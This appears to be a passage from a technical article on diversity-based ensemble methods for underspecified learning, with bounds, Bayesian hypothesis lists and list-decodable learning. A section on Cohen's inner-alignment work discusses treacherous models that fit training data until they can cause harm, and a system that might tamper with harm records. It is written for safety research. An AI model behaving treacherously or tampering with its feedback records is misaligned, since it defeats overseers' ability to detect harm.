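To see why, we can write labels as +1 and −1, multiply two labelings input by input and add up the products. The sum is zero or less when the labelings agree on at most half of the inputs. Apart from h* and its opposite, the codewords come in opposite pairs whose members are both already heads, so a new diverse head's sum with each of them must be exactly zero. One codeword from each pair gives N − 1 mutually perpendicular rows, which in N dimensions leave a single perpendicular line. The only labelings on that line are h* and its opposite. The opposite is already a head, so the new head must be h*. An ensemble can therefore be one diverse head short of containing h* and still do no better than chance.

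Suppose we add heads one at a time, each at distance d or more from all the earlier ones, until no consistent rule that far away remains. Every consistent rule then lies closer than d to some head, because otherwise it could have been the next head. A packing with no room for another head is therefore also a covering, and its best head has an accuracy above 1 − d/N.

The strength of this guarantee depends on d. The full Hadamard code, with all 2N codewords, is a packing at distance N/2 with no room for another codeword, so it guarantees an accuracy only slightly more than 50%. For any h*, the squares of its N inner products with the rows add up to N², so at least one inner product has an absolute value of √N or more. That row or its opposite has an accuracy of at least 1/2 + 1/(2√N). For 100 inputs, 200 heads guarantee that at least one is at least 55% accurate.

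It is also hard to know when to stop adding heads. If a training run fails to produce another distant head, there may be no other distant rule to find, or the optimizer may have missed one. Only the first possibility supports the guarantee. Enumerating every rule could settle the question for small decision trees, but not for neural networks.

### The price of coverage

Two heads that give opposite labels on every target input guarantee that at least one of them is 50% accurate, because one is right wherever the other is wrong. The 199 diverse heads above have the same worst case, although an opposite pair would not usually be considered a good ensemble. No two heads can guarantee more if h* can be any labeling, because both may be wrong wherever they agree, and each may be wrong on half of the remaining inputs. Lee and colleagues use an opposite pair to show that heads can disagree completely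 while relying on the same features.

The number of heads needed rises quickly with the guaranteed accuracy. Suppose again that all labelings of 100 target inputs are possible and that some head must reach 90% accuracy. A head does so only if the correct labeling differs from its own on at most 10 inputs. About 1.9 × 10^13 of the 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) labelings are that close to a given head's, so at least 6.5 × 10^16 heads are needed.

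For any N and any x up to one half, at most 2^(N·H(x)) labelings differ from a given head on a share x or less of the inputs, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy. Covering all 2^N labelings therefore takes at least 2^(N(1 − H(x))) heads. For x = 0.1, the entropy is about 0.469, so the bound for 100 inputs is about 2^53.1, or 10^16 heads, a little below the exact count. For 200 inputs, it is about 10^32.

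| Guaranteed accuracy on 100 inputs | Heads needed, at least | Heads that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 36 | about 2,400 |
| 75% | 3.5 million | 250 million |
| 90% | 6.5 × 10^16 | 4.5 × 10^18 |
| 100% | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The middle three figures in the last column come from choosing heads at random. With that many random heads, the expected number of uncovered labelings is below one, so at least one choice of heads leaves none uncovered. Adding heads that are far from all earlier ones until no such head remains could require more heads. For 90% accuracy, the heads would have to be at least 11 inputs apart, and a similar count shows only that the process stops before 1.6 × 10^22 heads. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) includes an AI-generated proof that lowers the known upper limits on the size of such spaced-out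 sets, called packings, by a factor that grows exponentially with N. This lowers the limit on how many heads the process can add, but it doesn't change the minimum needed for a covering, which comes from counting labelings.

Coverage takes so many heads even when h* is not chosen maliciously. For any fixed set of 199 heads and an h* drawn uniformly from all labelings of the 100 inputs, the probability that even one head reaches 90% is at most 199 × 1.5 × 10^−17, or about 3 × 10^−15, because there are too many labelings for a few hundred heads to come near a typical one.

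In most experiments with DivDis and D-BAT, two heads were enough to approximate h*, although the datasets contain far more than two inputs. Benoit and colleagues therefore conclude that the learning algorithm must have biased the heads toward rules that work on the target data.

### Covering linear rules

The calculation changes when the hypothesis class restricts which labelings are possible. In Lee and colleagues' simplest test, the inputs lie in a plane. The training points are all in the upper left and lower right quarters, and each quarter has a different label. A straight boundary through the center fits these points if it passes through the other two quarters, so the consistent boundaries cover the 90 degrees from horizontal to vertical.

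Five boundaries, at 9, 27, 45, 63 and 81 degrees, cover this arc to within 9 degrees. If the target inputs are spread evenly in all directions, two boundaries θ degrees apart disagree on θ/180 of them, so at least one head is at least 95% accurate. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on this task and found that together the heads spanned the consistent boundaries. They take this to suggest that DivDis can cover the near-optimal rules well, given enough heads. If 20 heads were evenly spaced, every boundary in the arc would be within 2.25 degrees of one of them, and at least one head would be at least 98.75% accurate.

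That is plausible in a plane, but the number of heads needed grows rapidly with the number of features. Suppose every training example has d features that are either all positive or all negative, and their shared sign determines the label. A linear rule with no constant term then fits all such examples only if none of its weights is negative. These rules form the quarter circle above in two dimensions, and 1/2^d of the sphere of all directions in d dimensions. Dividing that area by the area within 9 degrees of one head gives a minimum number of heads.

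| Features | Heads for the rules that fit, at least | Heads for the whole sphere, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 163 |
| 5 | 277 | 8,833 |
| 10 | 130,000 | 140 million |

The actual number of heads needed is higher beyond two dimensions, because round patches must overlap to leave no gaps. Training data reduce the minimum for ten features about a thousandfold, to 130,000, which is still far more heads than anyone trains.

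A designer who expects h* to rely on a single feature needs far fewer heads. With ten features, ten heads that each use a different feature are enough to include h* exactly. If the expectation is wrong, these heads cover the consistent rules poorly. The rule that weights all ten features equally is 71.6 degrees from each head, so the best head agrees with it on only 60% of inputs. Small ensembles therefore depend on an assumption about where h* lies in the consistent set.

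### Finding the intended rule by repeated training

Covering is a demanding standard because it must work for every possible h*. A less ambitious plan is to retrain many times and hope that one run finds the right rule. If each run finds h* with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of K runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each run independently has probability p of finding the intended hypothesis, then at p = 1%, 100 runs have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 299 runs are needed for a 95% chance. For small p, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p runs. "Finding" the hypothesis can mean finding it exactly or reaching a stated accuracy, as long as p is defined the same way.

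This formula does not include the number of consistent rules. If training chose uniformly among the 1,048,576 labelings of 20 photographs, p would be about one in a million, and a 95% chance of finding h* would take about 3.1 million runs. Real training is far from uniform, so p could be much higher or practically zero. Designers rarely know which, because estimating p requires recognizing h* when a run finds it.

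The formula is also wrong when runs share a cause of failure. Suppose all runs start from the same pretrained network, and one such network in ten is suitable. Each run finds h* with probability 10% if the network is suitable, and never otherwise. A single run still has a 1% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of 299 runs finds h* is now only about 10%, because 90% of the time the network is unsuitable and no run can find it.

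If each run's probability of success, p, depends on a factor the runs share, the probability that all K runs fail is the average of (1 − p)^K over the values of that factor. This function is convex in p, so its average is never lower than its value at the average p. Uncertainty about the shared factor can therefore lower the chance that at least one run succeeds, but cannot raise it. Changing the random seed leaves most shared factors in place, including the architecture, the data and the training method.

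Lee and colleagues trained groups of two, three and five models on a version of their toy task with three input features, and measured how strongly each model's predictions correlated with each feature. Independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three features, so training more of them would mostly have produced the same mix again. DivDis heads came much closer to using single features.

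Making the runs avoid each other can reduce the number of heads needed. Suppose training is equally likely to find any of 100 rules, one of which is h*. If no head may repeat an earlier head's rule, 95 heads have a 95% chance of including h*, whereas independent runs need 299 heads for the same chance. No arrangement can do better while each head's chance p of learning h* remains 1%, because the chance that at least one of K heads succeeds is never more than K times p. A larger gain requires raising p, which a diversity term may do if ordinary training strongly favors the proxy. But the term may lower p if it drives heads toward stranger rules.

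### Why choosing a head costs so much less

Once the heads exist, picking the best of them takes few labels by comparison. The label bound from Lee and colleagues, introduced earlier, is

s = 2(ln 2K − ln δ)/Δ²

where s is the number of random target labels, δ is the allowed probability of a wrong choice and Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up.

The derivation is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, the error rate observed on s labels differs from a head's true error rate by more than Δ/2 with probability at most 2e^(−sΔ²/2). The probability that this happens to any of the K heads is at most K times as large. If it happens to none of them, the best head still looks best. Setting 2Ke^(−sΔ²/2) equal to δ and solving for s gives the bound. (Lee and colleagues describe a wrong selection as a superset of the event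 that some estimate is off by more than Δ/2. The argument needs it to be a subset, which it is.)

With a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 876 labels for 2 heads and 2,124 for 1,024 heads. Each doubling of the ensemble adds about 139 labels. Even 10^16 heads, roughly the number needed above for a 90% guarantee, would require only about 8,100 labels.

In practice, far fewer labels than the bound can be enough. One of Lee and colleagues' datasets joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, and the vehicle determines the correct label. If one head predicts from the vehicle with 75% accuracy and the other predicts from the digit with 50% accuracy, the accuracy gap is 0.25 and the bound is about 140 labels. Lee and colleagues found that 32 random labels worked, and that a single label was enough when they chose the input on which the heads differed most.

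Finer coverage makes selection harder because it places heads closer together. With 20 evenly spaced boundaries on the 90-degree arc, neighboring heads disagree on only 2.5% of inputs, so the gap is at most 0.025 and the bound is at least 21,000 labels. But confusing two neighbors adds little error. The same proof shows that about 1,340 labels are enough to choose a head whose error rate is at most 0.1 above the best, however small the gap is.

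When h* is equally likely to be any labeling of the target inputs, even a perfect covering doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because one input's label gives no information about the others. For 100 inputs, reaching 90% accuracy on average takes 80 labels with or without 10^16 heads, since guessing the other 20 gets half of them right on average.

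## Finite lists that provably contain the true hypothesis

When any labeling of 100 target inputs might be the right one, guaranteeing that some head is at least 90% accurate takes at least 6.5 × 10^16 heads. A much shorter list can be guaranteed to contain h* if the designers know something in advance about h*, or about where some of the data came from. Such guarantees have been proved in Bayesian learning, where the designers start with a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive, and in list-decodable learning, where they know a lower bound on the fraction of the data that is trustworthy.

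### Lists from a prior

Suppose the weights of all hypotheses in a class add up to 1 and h* has weight w. At most 1/w hypotheses can weigh at least as much as h*, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. A list of every hypothesis with a weight of at least w therefore contains h*, and for w = 1% it has at most 100 members. This guarantee requires no data, but h* must be in the class and the designers must know a lower bound on its weight.

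Data can shorten the list. If the labels contain no errors, the designers can drop every hypothesis that mislabels a training example without dropping h*. If the hypotheses that fit the training data have a total weight of W, at most W/w of them weigh at least as much as h*. With w = 1% and W = 5%, five heads are enough.

With noisy labels, a single mistake no longer rules out a hypothesis. Instead, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible label. Its posterior weight after seeing the data is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the observed labels. Unlucky labels can lower the posterior weight of the true hypothesis h*, so dropping hypotheses with low weight could drop h*. But if h* has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior weight never falls below δw.

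The proof tracks the reciprocal of this posterior weight. Let p be the current weight of h* and t(y) the probability that h* assigns to the next label being y. Let m(y) be the average probability that all the hypotheses assign to y, weighted by their current weights. If the label is y, the weight of h* changes from p to p·t(y)/m(y), so its reciprocal becomes m(y)/(p·t(y)). Because h* is true, y occurs with probability t(y). This cancels the t(y) in the denominator, so the expected new reciprocal is 1/p times the sum of m(y) over the labels that can occur. That sum is at most 1, so the reciprocal does not increase on average.

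For example, suppose h* has a weight of 10% and gives "cow" a probability of 80%, while the weighted average is 40%. The label "cow" would raise the weight of h* to 20%, and "camel" would lower it to 3.3%. The reciprocal of the weight would therefore go from 10 to either 5 or 30, and its expected value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.

The last step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a nonnegative quantity does not increase on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so it reaches 1/(δw) with probability at most δ. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the quantity to a share price. If a share that costs 100 had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, buying it to sell at 2,000 would make an expected profit. That is impossible if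 the price does not rise on average.

Since posterior weights add up to 1, at most 1/(δw) hypotheses can have a weight of δw or more. A list of all of them contains h* with probability at least 1 − δ. For w = 1% and δ = 5%, the threshold is 0.05% and the list has at most 2,000 members. For w = 2^−100 and the same δ, the maximum is about 2.5 × 10^31 members.

The limit of 2,000 hypotheses is worse than the 100 that the prior alone gives, but the theorem adds a safe way to drop hypotheses as noisy data arrive. If we keep only those with a prior weight of at least 1% and a posterior weight of at least 0.05%, the list never exceeds 100 members and may become much shorter. With probability at least 95%, it contains h* throughout.

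Another method avoids estimating w. It keeps every hypothesis whose posterior weight is still more than δ times its own prior weight, and this also retains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses this ratio of prior to posterior weight. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) traces closely related sets, built from likelihood ratios, to work by Herbert Robbins in 1970. But the list can be any length. It starts as the whole class, and a rule that fits the data as well as h* stays on it for as long as h* does.

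The bound on the posterior weight can barely be improved. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under its only rival, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. With probability δ, the true theory's weight drops from w almost to δw (if w is small), and no later data can restore it.

### Acting on a list without choosing from it

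In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use such a list in a program that imitates a person, the demonstrator, and can ask that person for help. Each hypothesis is a policy that the demonstrator might be following. The program ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least c times the total weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. With weights of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% and c = 0.1, it keeps the first three.

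Their containment theorem guarantees that the demonstrator's true policy stays in this set at every step with probability at least 1 − c/w. For w = 1% and c = 0.0005, this bound is 95%, as above. The set has at most 1/c members, because the nth-heaviest policy has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the n heaviest.

The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one policy goes left 90% of the time and another 40%, and both otherwise go right, the imitator goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 10% and asks with probability 50%.

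Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator's questions become rare. The expected sum, over all time steps, of the cube of its probability of asking is at most A(24/w + 12)/c³, where A is the number of possible actions. For two actions and the values above, this is about 3.9 × 10^13. The bound is very loose, at least in their toy example, where the imitator chooses restaurant features for a travel agency's clients. With 531,441 possible policies and c = 10^−14, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, while the theorem's limit on the sum is above 10^44.

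Their other results assume that the true policy stays in the set. Under that assumption, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's. If the environment also responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same set to theories about the world that predict how likely an action is to cause harm. If c < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at all times. When it does, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the set gives, so a system can reject every action for which this maximum exceeds a limit, without having to find out which theory is true.

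The method is overly cautious, since one theory that overestimates the danger is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. They gave 1,024 theories equal weights, so a 95% guarantee requires c below about 0.00005. When c was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when c was close to 1.

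### Why the data do not help under complete correlation

For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove the stronger result that the posterior weight of the true theory converges to 1. The theorem requires each theory to be a different probability distribution over the observations. When animal and background are completely correlated, the animal rule and the background rule assign the same probabilities to all the training labels, so they do not meet this condition.

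The ratio of their posterior weights therefore always equals the ratio of their prior weights. If the animal rule starts at 1% and the background rule at 10%, and the data eliminate every other hypothesis, the two rules end at about 9% and 91%. Both stay on the list no matter how much more training data arrives.

Bengio and colleagues describe such a case, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough c the set very probably contains both. If the records become inaccurate, the new data will favor the wrong theory, because the system learns only from the records. A system that takes every theory in the set into account might avoid tampering with the records, if the intended theory counts tampering as harm.

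The guarantee in such cases comes entirely from the prior. When four concepts always agree in training, 16,384 rules fit the training data. If these rules have equal prior weight, a list of every fitting rule with at least as much prior weight as h* contains all of them. If half of the prior weight instead goes to the four single-concept rules and the rest is spread evenly over the others, each single-concept rule has a weight of 12.5%. A list of four rules then contains h* if h* uses only one concept, but if h* combines two concepts, the list must again include all 16,384 rules.

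These proofs cover the highest-weight rules that fit the data and don't depend on disagreement between rules. A set of heads that are far apart may contain none of those rules. Target data can still shorten the list, because rules that agree on every training and target input can count as one. For example, a thousand such rules with a weight of 0.001% each have a combined weight of 1%, and the list needs only one of them for containment on the target data.

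### Lists from partly trustworthy data

List-decodable learning addresses a different problem, in which only some examples are honest, meaning drawn from the distribution of interest. The rest may be anything, including examples chosen by an adversary. The designers know only that the honest share is at least α. If α is one half, an adversary can supply a second dataset as plausible as the honest one, so no single answer is reliable, but a list of two might contain the right one. If α is 10%, the adversary can supply nine such datasets, and the list may need ten answers.

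Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) prove in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that lists of about this length are often enough. One of their algorithms estimates the mean of a d-dimensional distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. Given at least d/α data points, it very probably returns a list of at most a constant times 1/α candidate means, at least one of which is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. This error does not grow with the dimension. Dishonest data that resemble the honest data can shift the estimate only a little, and data that look very different form separate clusters.

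Their general theorem covers learning problems in which each example has a loss function of the model's parameters. It has two conditions:

- **Curvature:** every loss function must curve upward by at least κ in every direction, a property called strong convexity.
- **Limited variation:** the slopes of the honest examples' loss functions must vary by at most an amount S in any direction.

For any ε up to one half, the algorithm then returns at most 1/((1 − ε)α) candidates, which is 20 when α = 10% and ε = 1/2. At least one candidate is within a constant times (S/κ)√(log(2/α)/(αε)) of the best parameters for the honest distribution.

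Linear classification, the setting closest to the cow example, does not usually satisfy the curvature condition. Charikar and colleagues give a weaker result that does not require this condition. However, they describe its bound for linear classification as essentially vacuous, because a classifier with all its weights at zero does about as well.

They also show that a list and a few trusted examples are nearly interchangeable. The number of verified examples needed to choose among m candidates grows only as log m, as it does when picking a head. Conversely, if k verified examples are enough to learn the answer, drawing many groups of k examples from the untrusted data and learning one candidate from each produces a list. With α = 10% and k = 3, about one group in 1,000 contains only honest examples, so about 3,000 groups give a 95% chance of including such a group.

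### Linear regression and the need for varied data

In list-decodable linear regression, a share α of the examples follows an unknown linear rule and the rest are arbitrary. A list of every linear rule that fits a share α of the data would include the true one, but an adversary can make that list grow exponentially with the number of features. Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019), in *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, prove that a list with on the order of 1/α rules is enough if the inputs in the examples that follow the true rule are anti-concentrated, meaning that less than a share α of them lie on any one plane through the origin.

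Their argument is simplest when the data divide into at most 1/α groups, each of which fits some linear rule exactly. At least one group must contain a share α or more of the honest examples, and its rule agrees with the true rule on all of these. Two different linear rules agree only on a plane through the origin, and no such plane contains that many honest inputs, so the group's rule must be the true one. When the data do not divide this way, Karmalkar and colleagues sample from overlapping groups. If every plane contains less than a share β of the honest inputs, with β < α, then a list of 20/(α − β) rules includes the true one with probability at least 99%. For α = 10% and β = 5%, that is 400 rules.

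They also prove that some condition of this kind is necessary. For example, suppose every input has d yes-or-no features set by coin flips, and the true label is the value of one feature. If an adversary reverses half of the labels, the labels become random and unrelated to any feature. All d single-feature rules then explain the data equally well, so a list with fewer than d members can miss the right one.

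The sampling argument shows that a short list exists, but searching over all the groups is impractical. For inputs with a normal distribution, Karmalkar and colleagues give an algorithm that takes time (d/α)^O(1/α^8), which is polynomial in d for a fixed α, but 1/α^8 is 100 million when α is 10%. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) reached a similar result independently. *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) gives the first algorithm that recovers the true rule exactly rather than approximately, though with a longer list. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) proves limits on a broad family of algorithms, which suggests that some of the computation is unavoidable.

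Complete correlation violates anti-concentration as badly as possible, because if two features are equal in every honest example, all honest inputs lie on the plane where their difference is zero. The theorem then guarantees nothing, even if every example is honest. For α = 10%, the theorem requires the two features to differ in more than 90% of the honest examples.

The curvature condition of Charikar and colleagues fails for the same reason. Moving weight from one feature to the other changes no prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction. Penalizing the squared weights would restore the curvature, but the best parameters would split the weight equally between the two features. The theorem would guarantee a candidate near this equal split, whichever feature h* uses.

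"Accurate" in these theorems also means accurate on the honest distribution. If that is the ordinary training distribution, the background rule already counts as accurate. If instead 10% of the labeled examples come from the target distribution and the mix rate is 50%, about 5% of the labeled examples contradict the background rule, so the correlation is no longer complete. Trusted data can reveal the intended rule only by supplying labels for examples where the two rules disagree, which are absent when the correlation is complete.

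### If the true rule has too little weight

The Bayesian guarantee has no such conflict with complete correlation, but it depends on w. Cohen and colleagues advise setting c a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they have no general guidance for estimating w. One prior they consider halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length, so long programs get extremely small weights.

Michael Cohen presented the work online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and the comments focus on this weakness. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a model that does well in training also has the intended goal. The commenters worried mainly about treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until they have a good opportunity to cause harm. Like the background rule, such a model fits all the training data, but its departure from the intended rule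 is deliberately timed.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in which the number of questions must grow as 1/w. Suppose N hypotheses have equal weight w = 1/N and only one is true. In each of N decisions, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. When the true hypothesis is the one that disagrees, the others would all lead to the same catastrophic action. The imitator cannot tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time. Christiano expected the prior weight of a correct model of a person to be so small that this would require far too many questions.

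Cohen replied that ordinary data would quickly eliminate most of the rivals, since few hypotheses predict even one paragraph of text correctly. After that, what matters is the ratio between the weight of the treacherous models and the weight of the correct one. A small prior weight on the correct model is therefore harmless if the surviving rivals have little weight too. For example, if w is 2^−100 and all the rules that fit have a combined weight W of only 2^−97, the ratio W/w above is 8, so the eight heaviest of those rules include h*.

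Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that depends on this ratio. It assumes that the demonstrator's behavior is deterministic, that the true hypothesis has weight at least w, and that the treacherous hypotheses together have weight at most b. For a choice between two actions, the algorithm compares the total weight of the surviving hypotheses that favor each one. It takes the action with more weight if the lead exceeds b or if all surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks the demonstrator. At first, each answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. Once the surviving weight is down to about b, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least w. The total number of questions is therefore on the order of log(1/b) + b/w, which is around a dozen for b = 10% and w = 1%.

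Christiano accepted this analysis but doubted that b/w would be small. In a model described by a trillion bits, the intended version might easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. b/w could then be 2^100. Christiano argued that 100 spare bits leave room for about 2^100 variants of the treacherous model, not just one. Variants that behave identically can share one place on the list, but those that depart from h* on different inputs need separate places.

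Cohen expected the opposite. A treacherous model has to work out the correct prediction and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the correct prediction should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that part of a computation can have a longer description than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. They did not settle the question. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Marcus Hutter responded to six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016.

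Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", raised a different problem. Neural network training produces one model at a time by local search, rather than maintaining a weighted list of every hypothesis, so it may never reach a correct model even if the class contains one. Kosoy suggested that training from many random starting points might approximate the hypotheses with the most weight. Hubinger replied that models from the same training process tend to behave alike, which is the same problem of shared causes of failure that limits repeated training.

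### If the true rule is outside the class

Both Bayesian papers assume that the class contains the true hypothesis, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings. Bengio and colleagues show how the posterior can fail to converge when it doesn't. In their example, the coin is fair, but the prior allows only two hypotheses, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. The posterior swings between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other infinitely often.

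For independent data, Bengio and colleagues suggest a weaker result for such cases, in which the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" means closest on the training distribution, and under complete correlation that theory may be a proxy. Suppose the class contains the exact background rule but only an approximate animal rule, which mislabels 1% of the training photographs, and each rule gives 99% probability to the label it predicts. Each mistake then divides the animal rule's weight relative to the background rule by 99. After 1,000 photographs and ten mistakes, its relative weight has fallen by a factor of about 10^20, and more data would reduce it further.

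The designers could instead keep every rule with a training error of at most 1%, whatever its posterior weight. This would keep the approximate animal rule, but also every other rule with an error that low. The total weight W of the rules that fit would increase, and so would the number of heads needed to guarantee that one of the heads is the approximate animal rule.

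## Which sets of heads each diversity objective rewards

The Bayesian and list-decodable guarantees use lists chosen for their weight or their fit to part of the data. DivDis, D-BAT, and Daniels and colleagues' ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) instead find heads by minimizing a loss that adds errors on the training labels to a measure of how the heads' predictions on target data relate to each other. The three methods differ in how much disagreement gives the lowest loss, so they favor different sets of heads.

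In the running example, if the animal rule and the background rule together don't have the lowest possible loss, a perfect optimizer could move away from the right answer even after finding it.

### Three ways to score a pair of heads

Let P(a, b) be the share of target inputs that head 1 labels a and head 2 labels b, and let P₁(a) and P₂(b) be the shares for each head separately. The diversity term in DivDis is the mutual information between the heads, summed over all pairs of labels:

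Σ P(a, b) log [ P(a, b) / (P₁(a) P₂(b)) ].

Mutual information measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's. It is zero when the two heads are statistically independent and positive otherwise. If each head labels half of 100 target photographs "cow", independence means 25 photographs fall into each of the four combinations of labels.

A head that calls every target photograph a cow is also independent of every other head. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues add a penalty on each head's label proportions,

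Σ P₁(a) log [ P₁(a) / π(a) ],

where π(a) is the expected share of label a, usually its share in the training data. The full objective is the sum of the heads' training losses, plus λ₁ times the mutual information of every pair of heads, plus λ₂ times the penalty for every head. The designers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reward disagreement directly. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first head in the ordinary way. It then trains a second head on the same labels with an extra term, averaged over the target inputs and multiplied by a weight α:

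−log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two heads give to "cow", and the bracketed expression is the probability that they disagree if each head's label is drawn at random with those probabilities. When both heads assign 99% probability to their answers, the term is 0.02 on an input where they disagree and 3.9 on one where they agree. If both assign 100% and agree, it is infinite. With more than two classes, D-BAT counts one head's predicted class as "yes" and all the others as "no".

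Lee and colleagues reject total disagreement because exact opposites use the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure to use" because it is highest for exact opposites, so two heads that never agree count as having no diversity. Which measure is right depends largely on the mix rate m. If every target photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the animal rule is the exact opposite of the background rule, and total disagreement is correct. If half of the photographs show the usual pairings, the two rules agree on that half, so total disagreement is wrong there.

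ACE rewards disagreement on only part of the target data. With two heads there are two disagreement groups: inputs that head 1 labels "camel" and head 2 labels "cow", and inputs with the labels the other way around. The designers assume a lower bound on each group's share of the target data. With 1,000 target photographs and a bound of 5% per group, ACE ranks the photographs by (1 − p₁)p₂, the probability of "camel" from head 1 and "cow" from head 2. On the top 50, it adds the average of

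−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂

to the loss, which trains the heads to give those two answers confidently. It does the reverse for the 50 photographs with the highest p₁(1 − p₂). The term has no effect on the other 900 or so photographs.

ACE repeats this selection for every batch of data and gradually raises the bound from zero, so training first amplifies the few disagreements the heads already have.

### When the true concepts minimize the loss

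Daniels and colleagues call a loss "proper" if the set of true concepts reaches its global minimum. In their proofs, they consider two concepts and analyze only each method's diversity term, since both concepts fit the training labels perfectly.

For DivDis, the minimum is zero, because constant heads reach it. The true concepts also reach it only if they are independent on the target data. Suppose the animal rule labels a share a of the target inputs "cow" and the background rule labels a share b. If the rules are independent, they disagree on a share

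m = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

Conversely, a, b and m together determine how often both rules say "cow", which is (a + b − m)/2. Substituting the value of m above gives ab, as independence requires. The true concepts therefore minimize mutual information at exactly one mix rate for given a and b. That rate is 0.5 if at least one of the two concepts has balanced classes.

With unbalanced classes, the mix rate required for independence can be quite different. In the version of the CelebA face dataset used in these experiments, hair color is the intended feature, gender is the proxy, and the training data shows only blond women and dark-haired men. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate of the target data, which also changed the class proportions. At a mix rate of 0.5, independence would have required 0.59. At 0.75, the two concepts were almost exactly independent. At a mix rate of 1, the two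 concepts always disagreed, but 98% of the photographs showed dark-haired women, so knowing one label revealed little about the other. Independence would have required 0.96.

The proof leaves out the penalty on label proportions. This penalty adds a second condition, that each true concept must produce the expected share of each label on the target data. If one concept applies to 98% of the inputs and the other to 2%, no single expected share matches both.

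D-BAT's term reaches its minimum of zero only if the heads disagree with certainty on every target input. The true concepts do this only when m = 1. If both are certain, a single target photograph of a cow on grass makes their loss infinite, because they agree on it.

For ACE, the true concepts reach the minimum loss if neither assumed lower bound exceeds the true share of its group. Heads that have learned the concepts rank the members of each group first. If a group has at least 50 members, the top 50 photographs all belong to it, and both heads give the answers that the loss rewards. If it has only 30, the true concepts do not disagree in the way the loss rewards on the other 20 selected photographs, so the loss is above its minimum.

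The bound has to hold for each group separately. When CelebA's mix rate is 0.5, dark-haired women make up 49% of the target data and blond men 1%. If an assumed total of 10% is split evenly, each group's bound is 5%, which is too high for blond men even though the total is only a fifth of the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues therefore use a variant for unbalanced data that pools the groups and selects the strongest disagreements of either kind, so only the total has to be below the mix rate.

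The table shows the value of each diversity term for two heads that match the true concepts exactly and always assign 99% probability to the class they predict. The values apply to balanced classes and disagreement groups of equal size, and use natural logarithms.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, 10% bound | ACE, 50% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
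| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

### How little this guarantees

Reaching the minimum is a weak property, because many other sets of heads may reach it too. Daniels and colleagues point out that the true concepts also minimize ordinary training loss. Both fit the training labels perfectly, but so do two copies of the background rule. They describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for finding the true concepts, even with a perfect search.

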